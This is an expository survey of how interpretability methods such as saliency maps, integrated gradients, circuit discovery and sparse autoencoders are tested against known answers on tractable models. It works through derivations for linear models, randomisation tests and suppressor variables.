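# Analytically tractable models as ground truth for validating interpretability methods

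## What it means to test a method against a known answer

An interpretability method takes a trained neural network and returns a claim about what the network responds to or how it computes its output. The claim may be a heat map laid over a photograph, a list of the internal components that carry out a task, or a dictionary of the concepts that one part of the network represents. For most networks nobody knows the right answer, so nobody can check the claim against it. Some researchers therefore test their methods on tractable models, which are small or structured enough that a person can work out the answer exactly or to within a stated error. The answer a method should return on such a model is called the ground truth.

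Early work on image classifiers showed that visual inspection is a poor substitute for a known answer. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) studied maps that highlight the pixels thought to matter to a classifier's decision. They replaced a trained network's learned weights with random numbers, block by block from the output end, and recomputed the maps as they went. Some maps did not change at all, and others still showed a recognizable bird from the photograph after several blocks had been randomized. An ordinary edge detector, which uses neither a model nor training data, produced strikingly similar pictures. A highlighted outline may therefore reflect only the edges in the photograph, so a viewer who takes it as evidence that the network relied on the bird may be wrong.

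The problem extends beyond pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects reports that nearly every family of methods in use has produced plausible explanations of randomly initialised networks, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found brain regions that predicted social emotions. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) complain that current practice rewards explanations that are "persuasive rather than faithful". A faithful explanation describes the mechanism the model uses, as well as reproducing its outputs.

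Researchers have tried to validate interpretability methods without a known answer. One test randomises the network and checks whether the method's output changes. This catches only methods whose output ignores the model, and a map that does change with the model may still be wrong. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's verdicts also depend on the task, and that guided backpropagation, which had failed the original test, passed on specially designed images. The paper adds that in general "we have no knowledge of the 'correct' saliency maps". Another approach is to have experts judge the explanations, but Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that an expert may reject a correct explanation because the model has picked up a pattern that no human has noticed yet. A third approach is to delete the features that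 a method ranks highest and see whether accuracy falls. Haufe and colleagues object that accuracy can fall even when the deleted feature carries no information about the prediction target.

### Models, gradients and attributions

A model, for present purposes, is a function with adjustable numbers in it. It takes a list of features, such as pixel brightnesses or a patient's age and blood pressure, and returns an output. The adjustable numbers are the weights, and training sets them. The smallest model with anything in it to explain has two features:

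f(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ − 2x₂

The weights are 3 and −2, and at the input (2, 1) the output is 4. The gradient lists how fast the output changes with each feature. Because the function is linear, the gradient is (3, −2) at every input.

An attribution is a score for each feature that is meant to say how much it mattered to one particular output. The gradient itself can serve as one. Another, gradient times input, multiplies each feature's value by its gradient entry, which gives (6, −2); the two scores add up to the output of 4. Integrated gradients needs a baseline b, a reference input that stands for the absence of every feature and is often all zeros. It averages the gradient along the straight path from the baseline to the input and multiplies by the difference between the two:

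IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

Even on this model, the first feature scores 3 or 6 depending on the method, and a user can't tell from the arithmetic which score they should want.

Neural networks apply a non-linear function between the weighted sums. The most common is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If the example model becomes ReLU(3x₁ − 2x₂), nothing changes at (2, 1). At (1, 2), however, the weighted sum is −1, so the output is 0, and the gradient is (0, 0) because a small change to either feature leaves the output at 0. All three attributions (with a baseline of zeros) now give both features a score of zero, even though the second feature pushed the sum below zero. Whether zero is the right score depends on how one defines "mattered".

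A layer is a row of such units, all taking the same inputs with different weights. A deep network stacks layers, so the outputs of one layer, called its activations, become the inputs of the next.

Transformers are the networks used in today's language models. They split text into tokens and keep a vector, a list of numbers, for each one. Components called attention heads carry information from one token's position to another's, and small layered networks transform each position separately. Every component adds its result to the vector at that position.

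A circuit is the subset of a network's components and connections that a researcher claims carries out a given task. Researchers usually consider a proposed circuit successful if it reproduces the model's performance on that task when they disable everything else.

Sparse autoencoders are meant to deal with superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. Many researchers think networks do this, and it would explain why single units often respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to reconstruct the first network's activations from a few active units, called latents. Researchers hope that each latent will match one feature. In the standard form, training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total activity of the latents.

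### Function, mechanism and data

"The right answer" can refer to the function a model computes (which output goes with which input), the mechanism that computes it, or the process that generated the model's data. A person can know one of these without knowing the others.

Exclusive-or (XOR) is the function of two binary inputs that returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A network with just two hidden ReLU units can compute it in more than one way. Network A has the hidden units ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), and outputs the first minus twice the second. Network B has the hidden units ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁), and outputs their sum.

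| Input | Hidden units in A | Hidden units in B | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Network A counts the ones and cancels the count when it reaches two. Network B has one detector for "first without second" and another for the reverse. An explanation that attributes A's counting to B would predict every output in the table and still be wrong about B. (The two do come apart off the table: at (0.5, 0.5) A returns 1 and B returns 0. So "the same function" always means the same on some stated set of inputs.)

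Even knowing every weight in a network may not settle which explanation of it is correct. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on XOR and found that several incompatible explanations of the same network passed the field's own tests. Barez and colleagues list as an open question whether mechanistic explanations have an objective ground truth at all, partly because someone has to choose the level of description. Researchers can still fix a level, such as the steps of a program, and test whether a method finds the answer at that level.

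A model's function and mechanism don't determine how its features relate to the target in the data. Consider the model x₁ − x₂. If the two features are independent measurements that both bear on the target, the model pools evidence. If x₁ is the target plus noise and x₂ is the noise alone, the model subtracts noise, and x₂ is a suppressor variable, which carries no information about the target by itself. The function and mechanism are the same in both cases, so nobody could tell the cases apart from the weights. The gradient, (1, −1), correctly describes the function in either case, and it misleads only a user who takes it as a list of the features that carry information about the target, for instance a disease.

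An interpretability algorithm often ends up as its own definition of importance. Haufe and colleagues trace this to researchers writing down an algorithm first and seldom stating what a correct output would be. A test against ground truth at least requires someone to write down the correct answer before running the method.

### Four sources of ground truth

Algebra is the strictest source of known answers. The researcher picks a model simple enough to solve, often together with a formula for the data, and derives both what a method returns and what it should return. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) did this in *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks* with a linear model and linearly generated data, so they controlled both the function and the data. A derivation holds for every model and dataset that meets its assumptions, including untested ones.

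Transformers quickly become too complex to analyze with algebra, so Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) started from a known mechanism instead. Their compiler, *Tracr*, translates short human-readable programs, for tasks such as sorting a list, into the weights of a working transformer. Compilation guarantees the mechanism because the weights carry out the steps of the program, and the researcher knows where in the network each variable is stored.

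Compiled weights, however, are mostly zeros and look little like trained weights. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) tried to get more natural weights by training a transformer to follow a known circuit. During training they replace an activation with the value it would have had on a different input, make the matching swap in the circuit, and penalise the network if the two outputs disagree. They also penalise it if a swap outside the circuit changes the output. The resulting guarantee is weaker than a compiler's and rests on measurement. On inputs like those tested, swapping a part of the circuit has the effect that the circuit predicts, and swapping any other part of the network has no effect. The guarantee does not extend to unusual inputs, or necessarily to other kinds of intervention. When Gupta and colleagues set activations to zero instead of swapping them, parts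 outside the circuit did affect the output. They acknowledge that their circuits may therefore be "not entirely true", but note that many researchers distrust that kind of intervention.

Sparse autoencoders need no network to be tested on, only activations, and a researcher can make those up. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and generated each activation vector x as a sum of the few that were switched on:

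x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + a₃₂₀₀f₃₂₀₀

Here each f is a feature direction and each a is its strength, which is zero for all but about 20 features at a time. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) supplies larger datasets of the same general kind, with features that are correlated or arranged in hierarchies, as its makers expect them to be in language models. Synthetic data of this kind comes with a complete list of the true features and a record of when each is active. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) claims that an autoencoder's true quality can be computed only on synthetic models. However, superposition is built into the data by assumption, and no network ever used these features to compute anything.

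### The argument from the simplest case

Testing an explanation method on a network with two weights is relevant to networks with billions because, Kindermans and colleagues argue, such methods should work "in the limit of simplicity". A linear model is the simplest neural network, so a method offered for neural networks in general should also work on linear models. If it gives the wrong answer there, it doesn't work for neural networks in general, and its defenders need to explain why adding layers would fix the problem. Kindermans and colleagues think the shortcomings they derive for linear models carry over to non-linear ones.

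Gupta and colleagues make much the same argument for circuits. They call their benchmark "a worst-case analysis", meaning that a method which cannot recover the circuit of a tiny transformer will not give faithful results on a state-of-the-art language model. Lindner and colleagues compare the usual practice to inventing a microscope lens without ever pointing it at a familiar shape, but they call tests on compiled models "a minimum bar rather than a full validation". That seems right, because a pass shows only that the method works on the model tested, while a single failure disproves the claim that it works on every model.

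The simplest case may be unrepresentative, which can make both passes and failures misleading. A method may pass because the test model lacks whatever makes large models hard to interpret. Each InterpBench transformer, for example, performs one task, whereas a language model performs many with the same weights. A method may also fail because the test model is peculiar. Gupta and colleagues noticed that their trained transformers had very small gradients, possibly a side effect of training them to agree perfectly with the circuit, and they suggest this as a reason why two circuit-finding methods that rely on gradients did poorly. (A third, which averages gradients along a path, did well on the same models.) If this explanation is right, the poor results are partly due to the test models rather than the methods.

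They also left sparse autoencoders out of their evaluation because they judged that such small models have too few features for the result to mean much. This is sensible, but it is in tension with the phrase "worst-case". Failure on a small model implies failure on a large one only if the small model is easier in every respect the method depends on, and a method designed to separate thousands of overlapping features may need thousands of them to work.

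A derivation is somewhat more useful here than a benchmark score because it identifies the cause of a failure, which researchers can then look for in a larger network. Algebra on two features can't show that the cause is present there, so that requires separate work on the larger network.

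## What gradient-based attributions reduce to on a linear model

A linear model with no constant term, f(x) = w·x, multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the products. The weights fully determine the model, so a few lines of algebra give the output of every common attribution method. The example here has three features, with w = (2, −3, 0) and x = (1, 2, 4), so f(x) = 2 − 6 + 0 = −4. The third feature has the largest value but doesn't affect the output, because its weight is zero.

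The gradient is w at every input. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the input, so it also returns w. Gradient times input gives wᵢxᵢ for each feature i.

Layer-wise relevance propagation looks different at first. It starts from the output and passes it back to the inputs one layer at a time. Under its basic rule, each input receives a share in proportion to its part of the weighted sum:

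Rᵢ = (wᵢxᵢ / Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ) × f(x)

On a linear model, the denominator equals f(x), so the two cancel and leave wᵢxᵢ. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) derives the same result for a linear layer inside a larger network and notes that gradient times input is the safer way to compute it. The fraction is undefined when the denominator is zero, as it is for x = (3, 2, 4), so implementers have to add a small constant.

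For integrated gradients, the gradient is w everywhere on the path from the baseline b to x, so

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ wᵢ dα = wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ)

| Method | Formula | Scores in the example | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad | wᵢ | 2, −3, 0 | −1 |
| Gradient times input | wᵢxᵢ | 2, −6, 0 | −4 |
| Relevance propagation, basic rule | wᵢxᵢ | 2, −6, 0 | −4 |
| Integrated gradients, b = (0, 0, 0) | wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ) | 2, −6, 0 | −4 |
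| Integrated gradients, b = (1, 1, 1) | wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ) | 0, −3, 0 | −3 |

In the last row, changing the baseline lowers the first feature's score from 2 to 0, even though the model and the input stay the same.

Adebayo and colleagues print a different result for integrated gradients, (xᵢ − bᵢ)wᵢ/2. Their integral contains wα where it should contain w. They probably differentiated f(b + α(x − b)) with respect to the endpoint x instead of the point on the path, which introduces the extra α. Integrated gradients satisfies completeness, meaning that its scores add up to f(x) − f(b). With a zero baseline that difference is −4, but the halved scores (1, −3, 0) add up to −2. The error doesn't affect the paper's argument, because halving every score changes neither the ranking nor the look of a map, but it would mislead a programmer who tested an implementation against the printed formula.

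Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, proved that the agreement extends to two more methods when the baseline is zero. One is DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its activation at the baseline, and the other is occlusion, which sets one feature to zero and records the change in output. That leaves a user of a linear model with two candidate answers, w and w times x. Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model of total capital, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂, where x₁ = $100,000 and x₂ = $1,000 are two investments. The gradient favours the second investment, because an extra dollar there returns about ten times as much. Gradient times input favours the first, which accounts for $105,000 of the $115,000 total. Both answers are correct, to different questions. (Whether w is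 what a user should want at all depends on the data as well as the model.)

### The input inside the map

The product wᵢxᵢ has the input as a factor. If x is an image, a pixel with value zero gets a score of zero under any weights, and a bright pixel gets a high score unless its weight is small. Random weights therefore produce a speckled copy of the image. The gradient of the same model is white noise that doesn't depend on the image.

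Without using a network, Adebayo and colleagues tested how much the input dominates the product of gradient and input. They multiplied each ImageNet photograph x separately by two random vectors, u and v, which stood in for gradients. The two products stayed similar even when u and v differed drastically. They concluded that a method close to gradient times input might mostly return the input when the gradient looks like noise, as it tends to in deep networks.

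Whether such maps count as similar depends on whether the comparison keeps the signs of the scores. For a viewer who sees only brightness, the signs are lost, and the logarithms of the two scores for pixel i are log|xᵢ| + log|uᵢ| and log|xᵢ| + log|vᵢ|. Both contain log|xᵢ|, so the two maps rank the pixels in partly the same order. If a program keeps the signs, xᵢuᵢ and xᵢvᵢ agree in sign half the time, and the correlation between the maps averages out to zero.

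### Randomising weights and labels

Experiments on real networks gave much the results this algebra suggests. Adebayo and colleagues ran their block-by-block randomisation in 17 steps on Inception v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. They also ran it on smaller networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing). The gradient passed the test because its map changed. The maps from integrated gradients and gradient times input still looked similar to the originals, and the rank correlation between absolute scores stayed high, but the signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

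Adebayo and colleagues also shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. On test images, these networks do no better than guessing. Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave scores with different signs for these networks, but the digit was still plainly visible in the maps, and Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst could mistake the maps for legitimate explanations.

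They had reported the first of these results in a workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018). Two of the inventors of integrated gradients, Sundararajan and Taly (2018), replied in *A Note about*, which traces the high correlations on MNIST to two choices in the analysis, including black pixels and discarding signs. Nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black. With a black baseline, those pixels score exactly zero for every network, and shared zeros inflate a rank correlation of absolute values. Two random vectors correlate at more than 0.8 by this measure when half their entries are zero in the same places. On the non-black pixels alone, the correlation dropped sharply once the output layer was random and levelled off at about 0.4. Sundararajan and Taly measured a similar correlation, 0.42, after multiplying one digit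 by each of two random vectors, so the shared factor x accounts for the correlation that remained. When they also kept the signs, the correlation went to zero.

On a linear model, integrated gradients returns the exact contribution of each feature, whether the weights are trained or random. The maps for the trained and random models resemble each other because both models received the same input. The scores are correct, but the picture is misleading because it discards their signs. This still matters because people look at the picture, as Sundararajan and Taly concede. The later paper by Adebayo and colleagues reports the correlations both with and without signs.

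A user can also remove the factor (xᵢ − bᵢ). *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) computed integrated gradients on an Inception model with and without it. Without the factor, the maps looked random from the third randomised layer onwards, and their structural similarity to the original map, a measure of how alike two images look, was almost half what it was with the factor. On a text classifier, both versions changed when layers were randomised. The entries of a token's vector don't form a picture, and Kokhlikyan and colleagues summed the scores along that vector, so positive and negative scores could cancel. The input therefore shows through visibly mainly when it is an image.

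### Why a convolution marks edges

The plain gradient escapes this problem on a linear model, but a single non-linear layer is enough to bring the image back. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that slides one 3 × 3 filter w over an image, applies a ReLU at every position, and adds up the results:

l(x) = Σᵢⱼ ReLU((w∗x)ᵢⱼ)

Here (w∗x)ᵢⱼ is the filter's output at position (i, j). Each pixel affects the nine filter outputs around it. Write aᵢⱼ = 1 if the ReLU at (i, j) is on, meaning that its input is zero or more, and aᵢⱼ = 0 otherwise. A ReLU has slope 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off, so away from the border the chain rule gives

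∂l/∂xᵢⱼ = Σₖ Σₘ aᵢ₊ₖ,ⱼ₊ₘ wₖₘ, with k and m each running over −1, 0 and 1

The image affects each pixel's gradient only through nine ReLUs, each either on or off. In an even region, all nine are in the same state, and every pixel gets the same gradient. Near an edge, some are on and others off, so the gradient sums only some of the weights and takes a different value.

In a one-dimensional example, the filter is (1, −2, 1), and the signal steps from 0 to 1 and continues unchanged beyond both ends.

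| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Filter output | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ReLU on? | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

At position 5 the ReLU is off and both its neighbours are on, so the gradient is 1 − 0 + 1 = 2. The gradient is zero except at the step. A step twice as high would give the same bottom row, because that row depends only on which ReLUs are on.

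The zero scores in the flat stretches come from the convention that a ReLU is on at zero. The filter output there is exactly zero, where the ReLU has no derivative. Raising or lowering a single pixel in the middle of a flat stretch by a small amount ε actually adds 2ε to the network's output. Under the opposite convention, which common software uses, the gradient is 1, −2, 1 at positions 3 to 5, which still marks the step.

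Not every filter produces edges. The filter (1, 2, 1) keeps every ReLU on for this signal and gives a gradient of 4 everywhere. A filter needs weights of both signs to produce edges, and a random 3 × 3 filter almost always has them. If each sign is equally likely, all nine weights have the same sign in about 1 of 256 draws.

So an untrained network can have a gradient map full of edges. The map is correct, because the network's output does depend on where the filter's output changes sign, but it would be wrong to attribute the edges to training. Adebayo and colleagues derive this for a single convolutional layer and suggest that something similar may happen in stacked layers.

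### Objections to the tests

Critics of randomisation tests mostly accept that an explanation should depend on the model, but they dispute what a particular result shows. Yona and Greenfeld, in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images confounds the comparison. An MNIST digit is the only object in its image, so a correct map of a trained network may well highlight it. The map of a random network that passes its input along may highlight it too, so the two maps can agree even if the method has no fault.

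Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks in which a correct map must differ between trained and untrained networks. In one, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the one from the first group of classes, which it did with about 77% accuracy. With an untrained network, the gradient and guided backpropagation (a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back) highlighted both photographs. With the trained network, both methods highlighted only the espresso. Guided backpropagation is therefore sensitive to the model on at least some tasks. This is of limited help to someone debugging a classifier of ordinary photographs, because the map still looks the same when that classifier is broken. Yona and Greenfeld conclude instead that if both methods pass, the test may be too weak to help anyone choose between them.

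In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) object to judging attribution methods by how much their output changes when the model's weights are randomised. Guided backpropagation and several versions of relevance propagation change little under randomisation, yet they clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients in an occlusion test, which blurs the highest-scoring patches of an image and measures how far the prediction falls. Several of these researchers helped invent relevance propagation, so they had an interest in explaining the discrepancy, but their explanations can be checked.

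The usual similarity measures are lowest for statistically unrelated maps, so when low similarity counts as success, a method that returned random numbers would score almost perfectly. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which may partly explain why they score so well.

The order of randomisation also matters. Starting from the output leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test, and a faithful map should reflect what they still do. For example, in a two-layer linear model f(x) = c·(Ax), the gradient is Aᵀc. If column i of A is zero, feature i has a gradient of zero for every c, so randomising c cannot and should not change its score. Binder and colleagues prove a looser version for ReLU networks, where strongly activated regions tend to keep dominating the output when the upper layers are random. By their formula, if the activations in one group are at least ten times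 as large as those in another group with the same number of activations, the weaker group has only about a 3% chance of outweighing a positive contribution from the stronger one. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, so randomising that layer does not affect them.

Binder and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether randomisation affects a map at all, but cannot rank methods that pass. This seems right. The objection about lower layers is much weaker once every layer is random, as at the end of the original experiment, although skip connections remain even then. The objection about noise applies however many layers are randomised. Binder and colleagues admit that occlusion is imperfect too, since blurring patches produces unnatural images.

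A method can also be designed with the test in mind. Gupta and Arora (2019) compute a map for every possible label, compare the maps at each pixel, and remove the less relevant pixels from the final map. This change helps existing methods, including gradient times input, pass the test. On a linear classifier, the remaining scores would still be multiples of the input.

### Randomisation tests in 2025 and 2026

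Researchers still use the test but agree less about what it measures. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists it as a measure of fidelity and describes a later refinement that averages the result over noisy copies of the input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the weight and label tests necessary but not sufficient.

Some papers still use the randomisation test to score methods. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) reinitialises ten randomly chosen layers and scores a map by one minus the absolute correlation between its old and new versions, so pure noise would get a nearly perfect score. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses the test more cautiously, citing Binder and colleagues and treating it only as a complementary diagnostic. Its method is a form of relevance propagation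 that splits the network at a chosen layer. When the last three feed-forward layers of an image classifier are randomised, how much the maps change depends on where the split is, and the paper takes the largest change as a sign of greater sensitivity to the learned weights. But the earlier layers are intact, so a small change could mean either that a method ignores the weights or that it faithfully reports what the earlier layers still do.

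*What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) randomises every parameter, which avoids that ambiguity. Because its maps can look like the output of an edge detector, the paper compares maps from a trained and a fully random network on 100 ImageNet images. The correlation was 0.28, and the regions the two maps selected overlapped by only 4%. It is hard to judge how low 0.28 is without knowing how similar the maps of two random networks would be.

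*GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains graph-based models of the Earth system, makes that comparison by randomising the weights with five different seeds. Integrated gradients and gradient times input both do well, and the spatial patterns in the maps barely resemble those in the inputs. The failures of 2018 evidently do not occur with every kind of data. However, the linear case suggests some caution about correlations. If the scores keep their signs, x times a random vector is uncorrelated with x on average, even though x is a factor in every score.

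*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes turning the comparison into a formal hypothesis test, in which a finding counts only if it exceeds what the same method finds in randomised networks. Full randomisation is one possible null hypothesis, but a researcher could instead randomise a single block or use a partly trained checkpoint, depending on which explanation they want to rule out. The paper applies the test to probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read information out of a network's activations. The test removes some false discoveries and substantially shrinks the measured effects, though the paper still considers passing it a low bar.

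The same comparison has raised problems for sparse autoencoders. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained them on the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights that had the same mean and variance. They had another language model describe each latent, then scored how well the description predicted where the latent was active. Trained and random networks often scored about the same, although a gap remained for the smallest models. The metric still captured some information, since scores fell close to chance when they replaced each token's vector with fresh noise.

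Heap and colleagues offer an explanation that resembles the linear case. Text is already structured, and a random network may preserve much of that structure, so the autoencoder recovers it from the activations. But they also found a difference that the usual scores miss. Latents from the later layers of a trained network responded to a wider range of tokens than latents from random networks, which mostly responded to one token or a few.

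## A linear model with a feature that only cancels noise

On a linear model the gradient returns the weights, but a large weight does not show that the feature has anything to do with the target. The standard example is the model x₁ − x₂ with a suppressor variable, which comes from a 2014 paper on brain imaging by Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues. With s for the target and d for the noise, the features are

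x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

The model recovers s perfectly, and its weights of 1 and −1 rank the two features equally, although x₂ is independent of s. The suppressor's weight can also be much larger in magnitude than the weight on x₁. If x₂ contains the noise at a tenth of its strength, so that x₂ = d/10, the perfect model becomes x₁ − 10x₂.

Haufe and colleagues (2026) argue that suppressors are common in real data. They describe a disease related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure varies with age, so a diagnostic model can do better by using the patient's age to subtract the baseline.

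### The optimal weights

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, study a version in which the two features share only part of their noise. The target y is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and

x₁ = y + η₁

x₂ = η₂

Here η₁ and η₂ are Gaussian noise with mean zero, standard deviations s₁ and s₂, and correlation c. For someone who knows x₂, the best guess at the noise in x₁ is (cs₁/s₂)x₂. The optimal classifier subtracts that amount from x₁ and checks whether the result is positive. Scaled to a length of 1, its weights are

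w₁ = α and w₂ = −αcs₁/s₂, with α = 1/√(1 + (cs₁/s₂)²)

If s₁² = 0.8, s₂² = 0.5 and c = 0.8, the weights are about 0.70 and −0.71, so the uninformative feature, x₂, has the larger weight in absolute value. Adding x₂ to a classifier that uses only x₁ still raises its accuracy from about 87% to about 97%. If s₁² = 1, s₂² = 0.15 and c = −0.8, the weight of x₂ is more than twice that of x₁, so a user who kept only the top-ranked feature would keep the uninformative one.

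### What the common methods return

Because the model and the data are both known, Wilming and colleagues could derive what each method returns. In the table, h(x₁) = x₁ − tanh(x₁/s₁²) is the expected noise in x₁ given x₁ alone.

| Method | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ | With the first set of numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient; LIME, up to scale | α | −αcs₁/s₂ | 0.70 and −0.71 |
| Permutation importance | 2α + 2α²c²s₁² | 2α²c²s₁² | 1.91 and 0.51 |
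| Pixel flipping | 2α − α² + α²s₁²(2c² − 1) | α²c²s₁² | 1.02 and 0.25 |
| Partial dependence; SHAP | αx₁ | −α(cs₁/s₂)x₂ | 0.70x₁ and −0.71x₂ |
| Conditional SHAP | αx₁ − ½αc²h(x₁) − ½α(cs₁/s₂)x₂ | ½αc²h(x₁) − ½α(cs₁/s₂)x₂ | 0.70x₁ − 0.22h(x₁) − 0.36x₂ and 0.22h(x₁) − 0.36x₂ |
| M-plot | αx₁ − αc²h(x₁) | 0 | 0.70x₁ − 0.45h(x₁) and 0 |
| Pattern | α + αs₁²(1 − c²) | 0 | 0.91 and 0 |

Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values across the dataset and records how much the model's error rises, measured here as squared error. Shuffling x₂ breaks its link with the noise in x₁, so the model subtracts noise from a different sample. Pixel flipping removes the feature, which for a linear model means setting its weight to zero. This leaves the noise in x₁ but adds none from another sample, so the score for x₂ is exactly half as large. Both methods rank x₁ first, and both give x₂ a positive score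 whenever c is not zero. Pixel flipping is also the deletion test researchers use to check attributions, and on this model an attribution would score better on that test for giving x₂ some importance.

A partial dependence plot shows the average output when one feature is held at a given value and the others vary as they do in the data. For a linear model, the plot is a straight line whose slope is that feature's weight. LIME samples points around the input, fits a linear model to the outputs there and reports the fitted weights. Since the original model is linear, LIME recovers w up to a scaling factor. A counterfactual explanation gives the nearest input that would flip the decision. That input lies along w from the original, so here x₂ changes slightly more than x₁.

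SHAP uses Shapley values from game theory: it adds features one at a time, records how much each one changes the expected output, and averages these changes over all possible orders. The common version ignores correlations when it fills in missing features. On a linear model, this version gives each feature its weight times the difference between its value and its mean. Both means are zero here, so the result equals gradient times input.

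Conditional SHAP fills in missing features using their distribution given the known ones, and it can still give credit to x₂. At the input (1.5, 0), ordinary SHAP gives x₂ a score of zero, while conditional SHAP gives it 0.12. An x₁ value of 1.5 suggests that some of it is noise. Learning that x₂ is zero makes noise less likely, so the expected output rises, and x₂ gets half of that increase because it comes second in half of the orders. The score reflects a real relationship, because x₂ does help predict y once x₁ is known, though not by itself.

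For a linear model, integrated gradients gives feature i the score wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ), where wᵢ is the feature's weight and bᵢ is its baseline. Wilming and colleagues instead print α(x₁² − b²)/2, which wrongly squares the input and baseline. Their conclusion still holds, since x₂ gets a non-zero score unless it equals its baseline.

The M-plot does give x₂ zero. It shows the average output among cases with a given value of the feature. Cases with a high x₂ also tend to have a high x₁, and the two effects on the output cancel. FIRM, a related measure, takes the standard deviation of this curve, so it also gives zero.

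Shapley values based on R², the share of the target's variance that a model explains, can go either way. If the researcher reuses the full model's weights for every subset of features, x₂ gets zero. If they refit the model each time by least squares, R² rises from 0.56 with x₁ alone to 0.78 with both features, and x₂ gets half the increase, or 0.11. (The formula in the paper gives −0.11, because it uses weights scaled to a length of 1 in place of fitted ones.)

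### The pattern

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues proposed replacing the weights with what they call the pattern, the covariance of each feature with the model's output. Covariance measures how far two quantities vary together. For the optimal classifier, the two entries are

Cov(x₂, f) = w₁cs₁s₂ + w₂s₂² = αcs₁s₂ − αcs₁s₂ = 0

Cov(x₁, f) = w₁(1 + s₁²) + w₂cs₁s₂ = α(1 + s₁²(1 − c²))

The 1 in the second line is the variance of the target. Wilming and colleagues leave it out because they use the covariance of the noise where the definition requires the covariance of the features. Their value for x₁ is αs₁²(1 − c²), which is 0.20 instead of 0.91. The score for x₂ is zero either way, but the error matters when c is close to 1, because the classifier is then almost perfect and their formula gives almost no importance to the only feature that carries the signal.

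The zero for x₂ also depends on the model being optimal. The model f(x) = x₁ ignores x₂, but its output still contains the noise, so its covariance with x₂ is cs₁s₂, or about 0.51. The pattern therefore gives a positive score to a feature that the model doesn't use and that has no association with the target. Taking the covariance with the target instead would avoid this, giving 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, but these values are the same for every model, so they can't be used to explain any particular one.

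### PatternNet and PatternAttribution

Kindermans and colleagues extended the pattern to deep networks. They write the input as x = yp + εq, where y is the target, ε is noise, and p and q are fixed directions. The direction p is the pattern, yp is the signal, and εq is the distractor. They call the weight vector w the filter because it has to let the target through and block the distractor, which requires w·p = 1 and w·q = 0.

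In their example p = (1, 0) and q = (1, 1), so w = (1, −1). If q changes to (1, 2), the filter becomes (1, −½), even though the signal has not changed. With two features and one distractor, the direction of the filter depends entirely on the distractor. The filter points in the same direction as the signal pattern p only in special cases, for instance when the noise is independent and equally strong in every feature, so that no choice of weights can cancel it.

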